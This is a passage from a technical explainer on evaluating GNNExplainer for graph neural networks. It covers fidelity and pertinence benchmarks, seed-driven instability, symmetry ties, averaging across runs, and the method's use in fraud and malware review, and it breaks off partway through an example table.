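RDT-fidelity, a measure from *Zorro* that the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) also uses, keeps the network fixed and replaces the features outside the explanation with random values instead of deleting them. For example, if an explanation keeps two of a paper's five words, the test repeatedly fills in the other features at random. If the prediction stays the same 90 times out of 100, the score is 0.9. The test covers only features, so it can't assess an edge ranking.

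Robust fidelity, which Chen and colleagues used, applies a similar idea to edges by changing only a small part of the graph at a time. It measures necessity by deleting each explanation edge with a probability of 10%, and sufficiency by keeping the whole explanation and deleting each other edge with the same probability. For a molecule with 31 bonds and a six-bond explanation, the necessity test deletes 0.6 bonds on average and the sufficiency test deletes 2.5, so the molecule stays close to its original form. But the effects are also small. PGExplainer's necessity score on MUTAG was only 0.042, so a reliable comparison takes many samples.

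Another option is to compare each removal with random removals of the same size. Both produce unfamiliar graphs, so damage caused only by having fewer edges affects both. The largest recent comparison takes this approach.

### Pertinence: score order against random order

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni et al., 2026) compared eight explanation methods on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Five datasets each supplied one task about nodes and one about edges. Three of them (Cora, BA-Shapes and a network of GitHub developers) had class labels to predict, and two (film ratings and a synthetic graph) had numbers to predict (regression). Every model was a two-layer graph convolutional or graph attention network.

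Their main measure of accuracy is pertinence, the share of steps at which removing items in score order lowers the network's output faster than removing them in random order. For edges, they calculate it as follows:

1. Sort the edges in the computation graph from highest to lowest score.
2. Delete them one by one until the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100 edges, and record the network's output after each deletion.
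3. Repeat the deletions for the same number of steps in a random order.
4. Count the share of steps at which the score order gives a strictly lower output than the random order.
5. Average this share over 30 to 100 random orders.

Nerini and colleagues replace feature values instead of deleting them, taking the new values from a typical example with a different prediction. A result of 1 means that the score order was always ahead, and they treat 0.5 as the result of a random ranking.

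| Task | Features: GNNExplainer | Features: Integrated Gradients | Edges: GNNExplainer | Edges: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Node regression | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Edge classification | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient as the input grows from zero to its actual value, instead of measuring it only at the actual value. This addresses the complaint Ying and colleagues made about gradients in 2019. In the A–B–C network, the gradient for edge A–B at full strength was only 0.025, but the total over all strengths from 0 to 1 is 0.95, which equals the effect of deleting the edge.

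Input×Gradient, an even simpler method that multiplies the ordinary gradient by the input value, did equally well. Its pertinence was within 0.01 of that of Integrated Gradients in every column of the table. On a high-end graphics processor, Input×Gradient took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation and Integrated Gradients took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. GNNExplainer took 0.87 seconds in node classification and 1.75 to 2.74 seconds in the other tasks, so it was roughly 90 times slower than Input×Gradient at best. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default and consider GNNExplainer acceptable for explaining features in node classification.

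GNNExplainer's weak edge scores have been attributed to its lacking access to the network's internals and relying on random perturbations. That doesn't fit the method, which adjusts its masks by following gradients through the network. The random starting weights are a more likely cause. In node classification, deleting edges in the order GNNExplainer ranked them took 43 deletions on average to change a prediction. Pertinence therefore depends on the order of several dozen edges, many of which will have too little influence for GNNExplainer to rank reliably.

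The feature score of 0.90 may be high partly because the task is easier. Each paper in Cora has only a few of the 1,433 possible words, and PyG gives every absent word a score of 0, so a ranking can beat most random orders just by putting present words ahead of absent ones. The other methods' feature scores in node classification give this some support. The plain gradient (Saliency) scored 0.61, while Input×Gradient, which also gives absent words a score of 0, scored 0.94.

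### How far to trust the pertinence figures

Ties count against a method, so the chance level isn't always 0.5. In the three-edge example, deleting edge a changes the prediction immediately, so there is only one step to compare. A third of the random orders also begin with edge a and therefore tie, so the best possible ranking scores 0.67.

The effect on poor rankings is larger. If a neighbourhood has ten edges and only one affects the prediction, the best ranking gets 0.9, but a random ranking gets 0.19 on average, because it usually deletes several irrelevant edges first and each of those steps is a tie or a loss. An edge pertinence of 0.48 or 0.54 can therefore be better than chance. But ties can't easily explain the gap between GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients, because both methods explained the same predictions of the same networks.

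Nerini and colleagues required every competing method to score both features and edges, handle both classification and regression, and have an open-source licence. This excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, among others, so the results don't show that gradient methods beat every method designed for graphs. The results are also hard to reproduce, because the team's software is proprietary and other researchers can only request selected pieces of the code.

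The benchmark's ten tasks also don't include graph classification, such as predicting whether a molecule is mutagenic, and none of its measures tests how well GNNExplainer ranks nodes. The feature test combines each feature's scores across all the neighbours, so it checks whether the method found the right words but not the right papers. The 0.90 result therefore doesn't apply to a ranking of nodes, and the weaker edge result is the relevant one for a node score built from edge weights.

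*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark for node classification, found that no method was best on every dimension. The advantage of gradient methods in 2026 is specific to pertinence, which measures the effect of removing items, whereas GNNExplainer's loss rewards the effect of keeping them.

### Fidelity with a fixed number of edges

A result from September 2026 tests both effects together, on graph classification. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, define fidelity as the harmonic mean of two numbers:

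- necessity: |p(whole graph) − p(graph without the explanation)|
- sufficiency: 1 − |p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone)|

Here p is the probability of the predicted class. Fidelity is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either necessity or sufficiency is low. In the three-edge example, keeping edge a gives a necessity of 0.61, a sufficiency of 0.93 and a fidelity of about 0.75. In the network where either of two edges is enough, an explanation with one edge is perfectly sufficient but has a necessity of 0, so its fidelity is almost 0.

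Verma and colleagues kept the highest-scored edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer and calculated fidelity at four explanation sizes. Their MUTAG dataset is the one with 188 molecules.

| Dataset and method | 6 edges | 8 edges | 10 edges | 12 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GNNExplainer | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| MUTAG, PGExplainer | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| BA-2Motif, GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
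| BA-2Motif, PGExplainer | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Their own method, which searches for connected subgraphs, averaged 0.43 on MUTAG and 0.68 on BA-2Motif over the same four sizes. SubgraphX reached 0.8 on BA-2Motif with six edges. Many of these graphs therefore contained a small subgraph that was both necessary and sufficient, and GNNExplainer's top edges mostly missed it. The network classified every BA-2Motif graph correctly, so classification errors don't explain the misses.

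The comparison is not entirely fair to GNNExplainer. Verma and colleagues point out that the top edges of a mask need not be connected, while their method and SubgraphX consider only connected subgraphs, and they warn against reading the figures as a general ranking. Their method also optimises fidelity directly. GNNExplainer's original 2019 extraction procedure would have kept only the largest connected piece. But many users simply keep the top k edges, and the figures apply to the explanations they get. The BA-2Motif result agrees with the AUC of 0.52 that Chen and colleagues found on the same kind of data with a different type of network.

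GNNExplainer's best results are for sufficiency alone, the measure on which Kosan and colleagues recommended it for graph classification. They compared seven methods that learn or search for explanations by altering the graph, but no gradient methods. Their recommendation is therefore compatible with the results of Nerini and colleagues, who tested gradient methods but not graph classification. The case for GNNExplainer is strongest when someone needs a small subgraph that produces the same prediction by itself. For ranking edges by how much removing them would matter, Input×Gradient has done better in every task where researchers compared the two this way, with about a hundredth of the computation.

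## How much the scores change from run to run

GNNExplainer can score the same edges differently each time it runs, because its mask logits start at random values. When Kosan and colleagues explained the same predictions twice, the two runs agreed on about six of the ten highest-scored edges in a typical molecule and about three in film collaboration networks.

A list of top edges can change for four reasons:

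- **A new seed.** The seed is the number that fixes the random starting values. With a new seed, the scores change although the network, the graph and the prediction are the same.
- **A different network.** Two networks trained for the same task may rely on different edges, so their explanations may rightly differ.
- **An edited graph.** Adding or deleting a few edges can leave the prediction alone and still change the explanation.
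- **Symmetry.** If two parts of a graph are interchangeable, a short list may have room for only one of them, and nothing in the network favours either.

Researchers usually compare two explanations by their Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

### A new seed

Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer with three seeds on each trained network and kept the ten highest-scored edges. Within each dataset, the three pairs of runs had almost the same Jaccard similarity, so the table gives one figure per dataset. Two sets of ten edges with a Jaccard similarity of J share 20J/(1 + J) edges. The last column gives how many edges two random selections of ten would share, which is 100 divided by the average number of edges per graph.

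| Dataset | Edges in an average graph | Jaccard similarity | Shared edges out of ten | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 16 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 20 | 0.57 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.47 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.44 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.28 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 97 | 0.18 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

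The 0.80 on AIDS is less impressive because ten edges are more than half of an average graph, so random selections would already share six. Agreement is above chance on every dataset, but the true chance level is somewhat higher than the table shows, because the table uses the average graph size and graphs vary in size. For example, if half the graphs have 20 edges and half have 100, random selections share five edges in the small graphs and one in the large ones, an average of three. The formula gives only 1.7 for the average size of 60 edges.

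If some edges made the top ten in every run and random edges filled the remaining places, the overlaps in the table would require about 5.6 fixed edges on Mutagenicity, 3.8 on Proteins and 2.4 on IMDB-B. Real explanations don't divide this sharply, but the calculation gives a sense of how much of a ten-edge list is repeatable.

GNNExplainer was the least stable of the five methods in this comparison. RCExplainer, which trains one model on many graphs instead of optimising a new mask for each, had similarities of 0.85 to 0.91 on Proteins and 0.70 to 0.75 on IMDB-B. However, the sufficiency of GNNExplainer's explanations hardly varied between runs, so a run that selected different edges usually did not give a worse explanation. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one is complete.

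In a second set of repeat runs, the scores were less accurate and less stable. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, ran GNNExplainer five times and measured how many explanation edges differed between each pair of runs. They also measured accuracy, the share of the selected edges that belong to the known answer. The "by chance" columns below show the values expected from random selections in graphs of average size, assuming the difference between runs is measured as a share of the selected edges.

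| Dataset | Edges selected | Differ between runs | Differ by chance | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted house | 6 | 37% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Planted wheel | 8 | 52% | 43% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Planted diamond | 5 | 64% | 64% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Benzene | 6 | 73% | 73% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 5 | 77% | 78% | 0.23 | 0.22 |

On three of the five datasets, GNNExplainer's selections were about as accurate as random ones and changed about as much between runs. On the planted wheel, they were slightly worse than random.

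The number of optimisation steps may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues list 20 rounds of training and a learning rate of 0.01 as their settings for explanation methods. If GNNExplainer also ran for 20 steps, each logit could move by only about 0.2. The starting logits for a graph of 20 nodes have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the final order would mostly be the starting order. These results therefore may not apply to longer runs. Li and colleagues considered GNNExplainer too unstable for their main experiments and used three steadier methods instead.

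*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) also compared five runs, counting the edges that two runs did not share among their six highest-scored edges. The average count was 4.39 on Tree-Grid and 4.78 on a mutagenicity dataset. If each unshared edge counts once, two runs shared a little under four of their six edges on average. To reduce this variation, the paper adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's internal representations of the explanation close to those of the full graph. This lowered GNNExplainer's average to 2.13 on Tree-Grid, but only to 3.85 on the mutagenicity dataset.

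### Why the starting values have so much influence

Most of this variation can be traced to PyG's default penalties. The numbers below are derived from those defaults, not measured in an experiment, and would change with other settings.

Only the size and entropy penalties move the logit of an edge that has no influence on the prediction. If s is the edge's logit, m its weight and E the number of edges, counting both directions, the gradient on the logit is

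m(1 − m) × (0.005 − s/E)

The 0.005 comes from the size penalty and the term s/E from the entropy penalty. The two terms balance at s = 0.005 × E, the turning point described earlier, so edges that start above it drift up and edges that start below it drift down.

In an average Mutagenicity molecule, about one edge in nine starts above the turning point. After 100 steps, such an edge has a weight of about 0.85, even if it has almost no effect on the prediction. Uninfluential edges that start below the turning point end between about 0.2 and 0.3. An edge that clearly supports the prediction and starts at 0 ends at about 0.73, below the uninfluential edges that started high.

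The same reversal occurs in the three-edge example, where edge a supports the prediction and edge b has no effect. PyG would return exactly 0 for b if its coefficient were 0, so suppose the coefficient is 0.001. The turning point is 0.005 × 3 = 0.015. If b starts at +0.7, one standard deviation above the mean in a four-node graph, and a starts at 0, b ends at a weight of about 0.85 and a at about 0.73, so b outranks a. Across all possible starting values, this happens in roughly four runs out of ten, because b drifts up about half the time and then usually finishes above a if it started higher.

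If an edge has enough influence on the prediction, its weight rises from almost any starting value. In the average molecule, enough influence means that raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction loss by more than about 0.013. In a graph with 10 nodes and 20 directed edges, the threshold is about 0.05, because the entropy penalty on each edge is stronger and the starting values are more spread out. An edge below the threshold can end up with a high weight in one run and a low weight in the next.

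In larger graphs, uninfluential edges almost never drift up. An average graph in Proteins has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so the turning point is 0.73, more than three standard deviations above the mean. Chance instead affects which of the edges that drift down reach the top ten. If only four edges have enough influence to rise, edges that drifted down fill the other six places, roughly in their random starting order. With about 70 such edges, the same six rarely appear in two runs. This fits the low similarity on Proteins and IMDB-B, and the estimate of 3.8 fixed edges on Proteins.

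Kosan and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to a non-convex loss, meaning one with several low points, so that the result depends on where the optimisation starts. Ying and colleagues had noted that their method often ends at a local minimum that still gives a good explanation. The derivation above adds that the entropy penalty creates some of these low points whatever the network does. For each uninfluential edge, there is one at a weight of 0 and another at 1, and the loss at the two differs by only 0.005. Twenty such edges have about a million combinations of low points, and the total loss differs by at most 0.1 between them. Many different masks can therefore be almost equally good by GNNExplainer's own measure, which is consistent with the steady sufficiency scores.

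Running the optimisation for longer doesn't remove the dependence on the seed, because it moves each weight further in the direction set by its starting value. Removing the entropy penalty would stop the weights of uninfluential edges from drifting up, but those edges would still finish in their starting order. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable, but the scores still depend on which seed was chosen.

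### How a stability of 0.96 fits these figures

Nerini and colleagues reported edge stability of 0.96 to 0.99 for GNNExplainer, on a scale where 1 means identical explanations. Their measure compares the whole list of edge weights, whereas the Jaccard similarities of 0.18 to 0.80 compare only which edges are at the top, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The stability of two runs is 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between their lists of edge weights after each list is scaled so that its squares add up to 1. A stability of 0.96 therefore means a distance of 0.08. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are exactly proportional, is then 1 − d²/2 ≈ 0.997.

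Two lists can be this similar and still rank the edges in opposite orders:

| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| second | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| third | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| fourth | 0.27 | 0.30 |

These two runs have a stability of 0.96, although they share none of their top two edges, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0. The distance between their weights is small because all the weights are close to the same value.

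GNNExplainer's weights are often close together in large graphs, where the starting logits are less spread out. BA-Shapes, one of the datasets in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, has 700 nodes, which gives the starting logits a standard deviation of only 0.05. If all the edges in a node's neighbourhood were uninfluential and their weights drifted down to about 0.25, two runs would have a stability of about 0.97 even if they ranked the edges in completely unrelated orders. A stability of 0.96 could therefore come from a ranking that is mostly chance.

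Stability can't fall below 0.29 when the weights are between 0 and 1. Two long lists of random numbers in that range would score about 0.65, although Nerini and colleagues describe 0 as completely random.

In their guidelines, Nerini and colleagues call a stability of at least 0.95 "highly deterministic" and suitable for regulatory reporting, but they also warn that GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance. These statements conflict, and the warning is the better guide for anyone who uses the ranking. Nerini and colleagues advise running the method several times before relying on its scores.

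Anyone can measure stability on their own data with few runs by comparing every pair of runs, as Nerini and colleagues propose. Nine runs give 36 pairs, which would take 72 runs if each run were used in only one pair. The same runs can be used to compute the Jaccard similarity of the top ten edges, which is closer to what most users need to know.

### Interchangeable parts of a graph

Some graphs contain different parts that have the same effect on a network's output. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups sit on opposite sides of a carbon ring, and turning the molecule around swaps them without changing the graph. Such a rearrangement of the nodes is called an automorphism. The output of a message-passing GNN does not depend on the order of the nodes, so keeping one nitro group must have the same effect on it as keeping the other.

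A July 2026 study by Xu and colleagues found that 93.4% of the molecules in Mutagenicity, all 188 in MUTAG and 88.4% of the graphs in Proteins have at least one automorphism. In 25 MUTAG molecules, two nitro groups are interchangeable. Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients gave the two groups exactly equal scores, but GNNExplainer gave one group up to 2.93 times the score of the other. In the most extreme case, the totals were 3.515 and 1.198, although the network's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were identical.

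Random starting values alone can give interchangeable edges different weights. If all logits started at the same value, these edges would have the same gradient at every step and end with the same weight. The gap between their weights therefore measures the noise in a single run, and users can check it without running the method again.

Even when edges have equal scores, a short list may include some and leave out others. With a limit of ten edges, Integrated Gradients showed only one of the two nitro groups in 6 of the 25 molecules. The list didn't have room for all the tied edges, so their order in memory decided which group appeared. GNNExplainer also showed only one group in 24% of these molecules. Because there were so few molecules, the uncertainty range for this rate is wide, from about 12% to 43%.

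The choice of edges can also depend on the software. According to Xu and colleagues, the original GNNExplainer code keeps every edge above a threshold, so it keeps both edges in a tie, while PyG's top-k selection keeps only one. PyTorch, which PyG is built on, doesn't guarantee which tied item it returns, and the result may differ between a CPU and a GPU.

Some of these ties are between bonds that a chemist would tell apart. In the usual drawing of a nitro group, one oxygen has a double bond to the nitrogen and the other a single bond. The network that Xu and colleagues explained doesn't take bond types as input, so it treats the two oxygens identically. On average, 16.2% of the edges in a MUTAG molecule belong to a set of edges that differ chemically but that this network can't distinguish. If GNNExplainer ranks one bond in such a set above another, the difference does not come from the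 network.

Their remedy is to report all the interchangeable edges or none of them:

1. Group the edges that an automorphism can swap. Each group is called an orbit.
2. Score each orbit by the average score of its edges.
3. Add whole orbits, starting with the highest-scored, until the explanation has at least the requested number of edges.

For example, suppose edges x and y are interchangeable and have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and edge z has a weight of 0.6. An ordinary top-two list contains x and z. The orbit method assigns x and y their average weight, 0.5, so it selects z first and then adds both x and y, for a total of three edges.

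On MUTAG, this removed all arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges, took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule, and added an average of 0.43 edges per explanation. When the prediction is about a single node, two edges are interchangeable only if an automorphism that leaves that node in place maps one to the other.

Symmetry explains very little of the variation between seeds, however. When two GNNExplainer runs produced different explanations, the difference was a swap of interchangeable edges in only 0.4% of cases. The test counts only exact mirror images, so symmetry may contribute to a few more differences in combination with other noise. Reporting orbits would still leave most of the variation.

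Xu and colleagues also showed that a perfect stability score doesn't mean an explanation is the only valid one. They broke the ties in one set of scores in two ways. Always choosing the edge that comes first in memory gave a Jaccard similarity of 1 between runs, while choosing at random gave 0.80. In 93.1% of cases, the two explanations were mirror images and equally good. The same caution applies to gradient methods, which return identical scores every time, but those scores may still contain ties.

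### A different network

Kosan and colleagues also compared the explanation for a graph convolutional network with those for a graph attention network, a graph isomorphism network and GraphSAGE. These architectures differ mainly in how they combine messages. The ranges below cover the three pairs of seeds and the three comparisons of architectures.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
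|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 |

GNNExplainer's ranking changed little more with a new network architecture than with a new seed, so the part that stays the same across seeds mostly stays the same across architectures too. RCExplainer's similarity on Proteins fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.4 when the architecture changed, which casts doubt on the simplest interpretation of GNNExplainer's result, that the four networks rely on the same edges.

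The repeatable part of GNNExplainer's ranking may also be partly due to the size of the graphs. In a graph with ten edges or fewer, every top-ten list contains all the edges, so the similarity is 1 for any two networks. Either way, comparing single runs can't show whether two networks rely on different evidence. On Mutagenicity, two explanations that share six of their top ten edges could come from different networks or from the same network with two seeds.

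### Small edits to the graph

Altering a few edges of the graph can also change the explanation without changing the prediction. Li and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of explanation methods for GNNs, including GNNExplainer. It matters most when the person supplying the graph has a reason to hide what the network relied on, because you can't tell from the prediction that the explanation has changed.

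Random edits to a graph can also change its explanation. Kosan and colleagues added edges between randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes and compared the explanations before and after. Explanations from methods that train one model on many graphs, such as RCExplainer and PGExplainer, changed less than those from GNNExplainer. Explanations changed most on IMDB-B, where the graphs are dense and there are more edges to choose from.

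Some of the change in GNNExplainer's scores after a graph is edited comes from the random starting values. Even with a fixed seed, inserting an edge can shift other edges to new positions in the edge list and so give them different starting values. Changing the size of the graph also moves the turning point in the derivation above. A fair test therefore compares the similarity before and after the edit with the similarity between two seeds on the unedited graph. If the explanations before and after an edit to a Mutagenicity molecule have a similarity of 0.47, the edit has had no measurable effect, because a second run on the unedited molecule would have changed the explanation as much.

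An accurate explanation sometimes has to change when the graph is edited, even if the prediction stays the same. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, for example, deleting one makes the network depend on the other. Verma and colleagues try to avoid such cases by defining stability as resistance to edits that preserve the graph's main features. Their stability score also gives more weight to explanations with high fidelity, so it doesn't measure resistance to edits alone.

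XGNNCert, a defence by Li and colleagues, guarantees that some of the correct edges stay in the explanation when a few of the graph's edges are altered. It splits the graph's edges into many groups, combines each group with extra edges that aren't in the graph, explains each result separately and takes a majority vote across the explanations. Each altered edge can affect only one vote, so a few altered edges can't overturn a large majority. On graphs with a planted house-shaped pattern, at least two of the correct edges stayed in the explanation for any changes to an average of 6.2 edges. The guarantee depends on the explanation method used, and Li and colleagues tested it with PGExplainer, ReFine and GSAT, not with GNNExplainer.

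### Averaging over seeds

The simplest way to reduce seed noise is to run GNNExplainer several times and average each edge's weight. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging four runs halves it and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

By the derivation above, averaging ten runs is enough to separate clearly useful edges from uninfluential ones in an average Mutagenicity molecule. An uninfluential edge has a weight of about 0.85 in one run out of nine and about 0.25 in the others, so its long-run average is about 0.3. Its average over ten runs is typically within 0.06 of that, while an edge that clearly supports the prediction averages about 0.7. Ten runs take about 9 to 27 seconds per prediction at the speeds that Nerini and colleagues measured, which is above their recommended limit of 5 seconds.

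Another option is to count how often each edge reaches the top ten and compare that count with chance, especially in small graphs. In a molecule with 31 bonds, a random top-ten list contains any given bond about a third of the time. Across five random lists, more than one bond on average would appear in at least four, but only about 0.1 would appear in all five. Appearing in four of five lists is therefore weak evidence for an edge, and appearing in all five is much stronger.

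*A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, a genomics study of antibiotic resistance in the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*, trained five networks from different seeds and used GNNExplainer to explain the same ten correctly predicted resistant genomes with each. The networks' lists of the top 50 genes had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.32, which is an overlap of 24 genes. Nineteen genes appeared in all five lists, 24 in at least four and 28 in at least three.

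These figures imply that the five lists contained about 141 different genes and that about 103 of them appeared in only one list. A small group of genes recurred across the lists, while the rest changed almost completely. Both the network and the starting values differed between lists, so the study doesn't show how much of the change came from GNNExplainer alone. The study treats the ranked genes as hypotheses, not confirmed causes of resistance.

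*KG-bench*, a benchmark for finding new uses for existing drugs, calculates 95% confidence intervals for each node type's importance by resampling its drug–disease pairs 1,000 times. These intervals show how much the average importance of a node type depends on which pairs are in the sample. They don't show how much the explanation for one pair would change with a new seed, which can only be measured by rerunning the explanation.

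Averaging masks across runs can also hide alternative explanations. In the earlier network that responds only to the stronger of two messages, each run gives one edge about 0.7 and the other 0, and the starting values determine which edge scores high. Both edges average about 0.35, barely above the 0.3 of an uninfluential edge in the average molecule, even though every run gave a correct explanation. Keeping the individual masks avoids this, because they show that exactly one of the two edges scores high in each run.

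For the same reason, the edges with the highest average scores may not work as an explanation. They can combine parts of several explanations without containing any one of them completely. Users who want a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction have to check by running the network on the selected edges.

Averaging over runs gives interchangeable parts nearly equal scores, since two equivalent nitro groups have the same expected score. But a top-ten list may still have room for only one group, so averaging needs to be combined with a rule such as reporting whole orbits (sets of nodes or edges that are equivalent by symmetry).

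Averaging over many runs doesn't remove errors that recur in every run, such as the inflated score of an edge that affects the network only at half strength or the zero score of a node whose features are all 0. It also doesn't give the scores a sign. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. The gradient method Saliency gives identical scores in every run, but its edge pertinence in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark was only 0.57 to 0.68.

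## Using the scores to choose what to inspect

People often use GNNExplainer's scores to decide what to inspect first. A fraud analyst opens the highest-scored accounts, a biologist studies the highest-scored genes, and a security analyst reads the highest-scored blocks of code. Published tests give limited support for this practice. At eBay, the scores matched expert judgement about as well as a count of connections did, and in a breast cancer test, three well-known cancer genes ranked in the bottom third.

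### Inspection as a ranking problem

A reviewer has time to inspect only a few nodes, so the top of the ranking matters far more than the rest. The natural measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked nodes that are relevant. If four of the ten highest-ranked nodes are relevant, precision at 10 is 0.4.

A ranking can have a high AUC even if none of its top-ranked nodes are relevant. Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes, and the ten relevant ones rank 51st to 60th. Each of them outranks 940 of the 990 irrelevant nodes, so the AUC is about 0.95, but a reviewer who checks the top 50 nodes finds none of the relevant ones.

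The scores also have to do better than a simple rule, such as picking the nodes with the most edges (the highest degree). That rule needs no trained network or seed, and it often works. For example, a stolen card used for many purchases has many edges, and so does a heavily studied gene. If random picks are right one time in ten, and both degree and GNNExplainer are right four times in ten, GNNExplainer is four times better than chance but no better than degree.

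It is also slower because it learns a new mask for every case, a drawback that *SEFraud* (2024) points out for fraud detection. Nerini and colleagues measured 0.87 seconds per explanation for node classification. At that speed, ten runs on each of 1,000 alerts would take about 2.4 hours.

### Fraud review at eBay

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *xFraud*, compared GNNExplainer with both human experts and cheap rules. Their network predicts whether an eBay transaction is fraudulent. Its graph links each transaction to the buyer, email address, shipping address and payment method involved. The test had four steps:

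1. Pick 41 transactions at random from the test data, 18 fraudulent and 23 legitimate, and take all the nodes and edges connected to each. These "communities" have 82 edges on average.
2. Ask five experts to rate how important each node is to the prediction, as 0, 1 or 2, with at least two experts per node.
3. Give each edge the average rating of its two ends.
4. Count how many of the k edges with the highest human scores are also among GNNExplainer's top k. The hit rate is this number divided by k.

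| Ranking | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Degree | 0.464 | 0.716 | 0.924 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

Edge betweenness is the share of shortest paths in the graph that run along an edge. Both it and degree did slightly better than GNNExplainer, although neither uses the trained network. Rao and colleagues found that GNNExplainer did better in some communities and these measures did better in others, so they combined them with GNNExplainer's scores. On 20 held-out communities, one combination had a top-10 hit rate of 0.811, compared with 0.782 for betweenness alone. The top-5 hit rate was almost the same for the best combination (0.4555) and betweenness alone (0.4554).

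The test could not distinguish well between good rankings. On average, 21 edges in a community shared the highest human score, and Rao and colleagues broke these ties at random. With 21 tied edges, a perfect ranking's top five would include, on average, only 1.2 of the five edges chosen at random, a hit rate of 0.24. This limit may be why GNNExplainer and all 13 measures that take little compute scored between 0.441 and 0.469.

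The random baseline for five edges also looks too low. A random ranking's expected hit rate can at most double when the list doubles in length, so if it is 0.454 for ten edges, it should be at least 0.227 for five. GNNExplainer's advantage over a random ranking at five edges is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect target. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.53, on a scale where random ratings score about 0, and the pair that agreed least scored 0.31. An edge can also look suspicious to an expert without affecting the network's prediction.

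False alarms are a further problem. Rao and colleagues estimate that at a setting that catches a tenth of all fraud, one in three flagged transactions is fraudulent. Analysts would then read explanations of two false alarms for every fraud, and GNNExplainer highlights the evidence for a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct.

In one of their cases, the network flagged a transaction linked to a warehouse address that many buyers had used for both fraudulent and legitimate purchases. The scores highlighted edges that led the fraud team to these buyers. The team thought that either some purchases were frauds nobody had reported yet, or fraudsters were making honest purchases to build up their accounts. The team needed evidence from outside the graph to tell which explanation was right.

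### Finding the relevant part of a program

Malware detectors often use a control flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are possible jumps between them. An explanation can direct an analyst to a few blocks out of thousands. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared several explanation methods on such graphs and combined the rankings of the best ones, a step they call RankFusion. They judged the results by accuracy, fidelity and consistency, which don't measure whether an analyst finds the malicious code sooner.

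*A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes a system that stores subgraphs as known benign or malicious patterns. GNNExplainer or another method proposes each subgraph, and the classifier checks it before the system stores it. When the classifier flags a new program, the system searches that program for stored patterns, so an analyst can see a match with a known pattern and not just a list of weights. Because the check uses the same classifier, it can show that a subgraph is enough for the prediction but not that the code is harmful.

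If GNNExplainer misses a node, the inspection can be useless. In the double-free program described earlier, an analyst who read only the highlighted lines would see one call to free, which is harmless by itself.

### From single explanations to one shortlist

A biologist usually wants one list of genes for a disease, not a separate list for every patient. If all the graphs share the same nodes, researchers can combine the explanations by averaging each node's scores, taking the median, or counting how often the node reaches the top k. If the graphs have different nodes, as molecules and programs do, researchers can only combine the scores by type. *KG-bench*, for example, reports the importance of node types across drug–disease pairs.

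In the example below, four nodes have made-up scores in five graphs, and the shortlist has room for two.

| Node | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 | Graph 4 | Graph 5 | Mean | Median | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2 |
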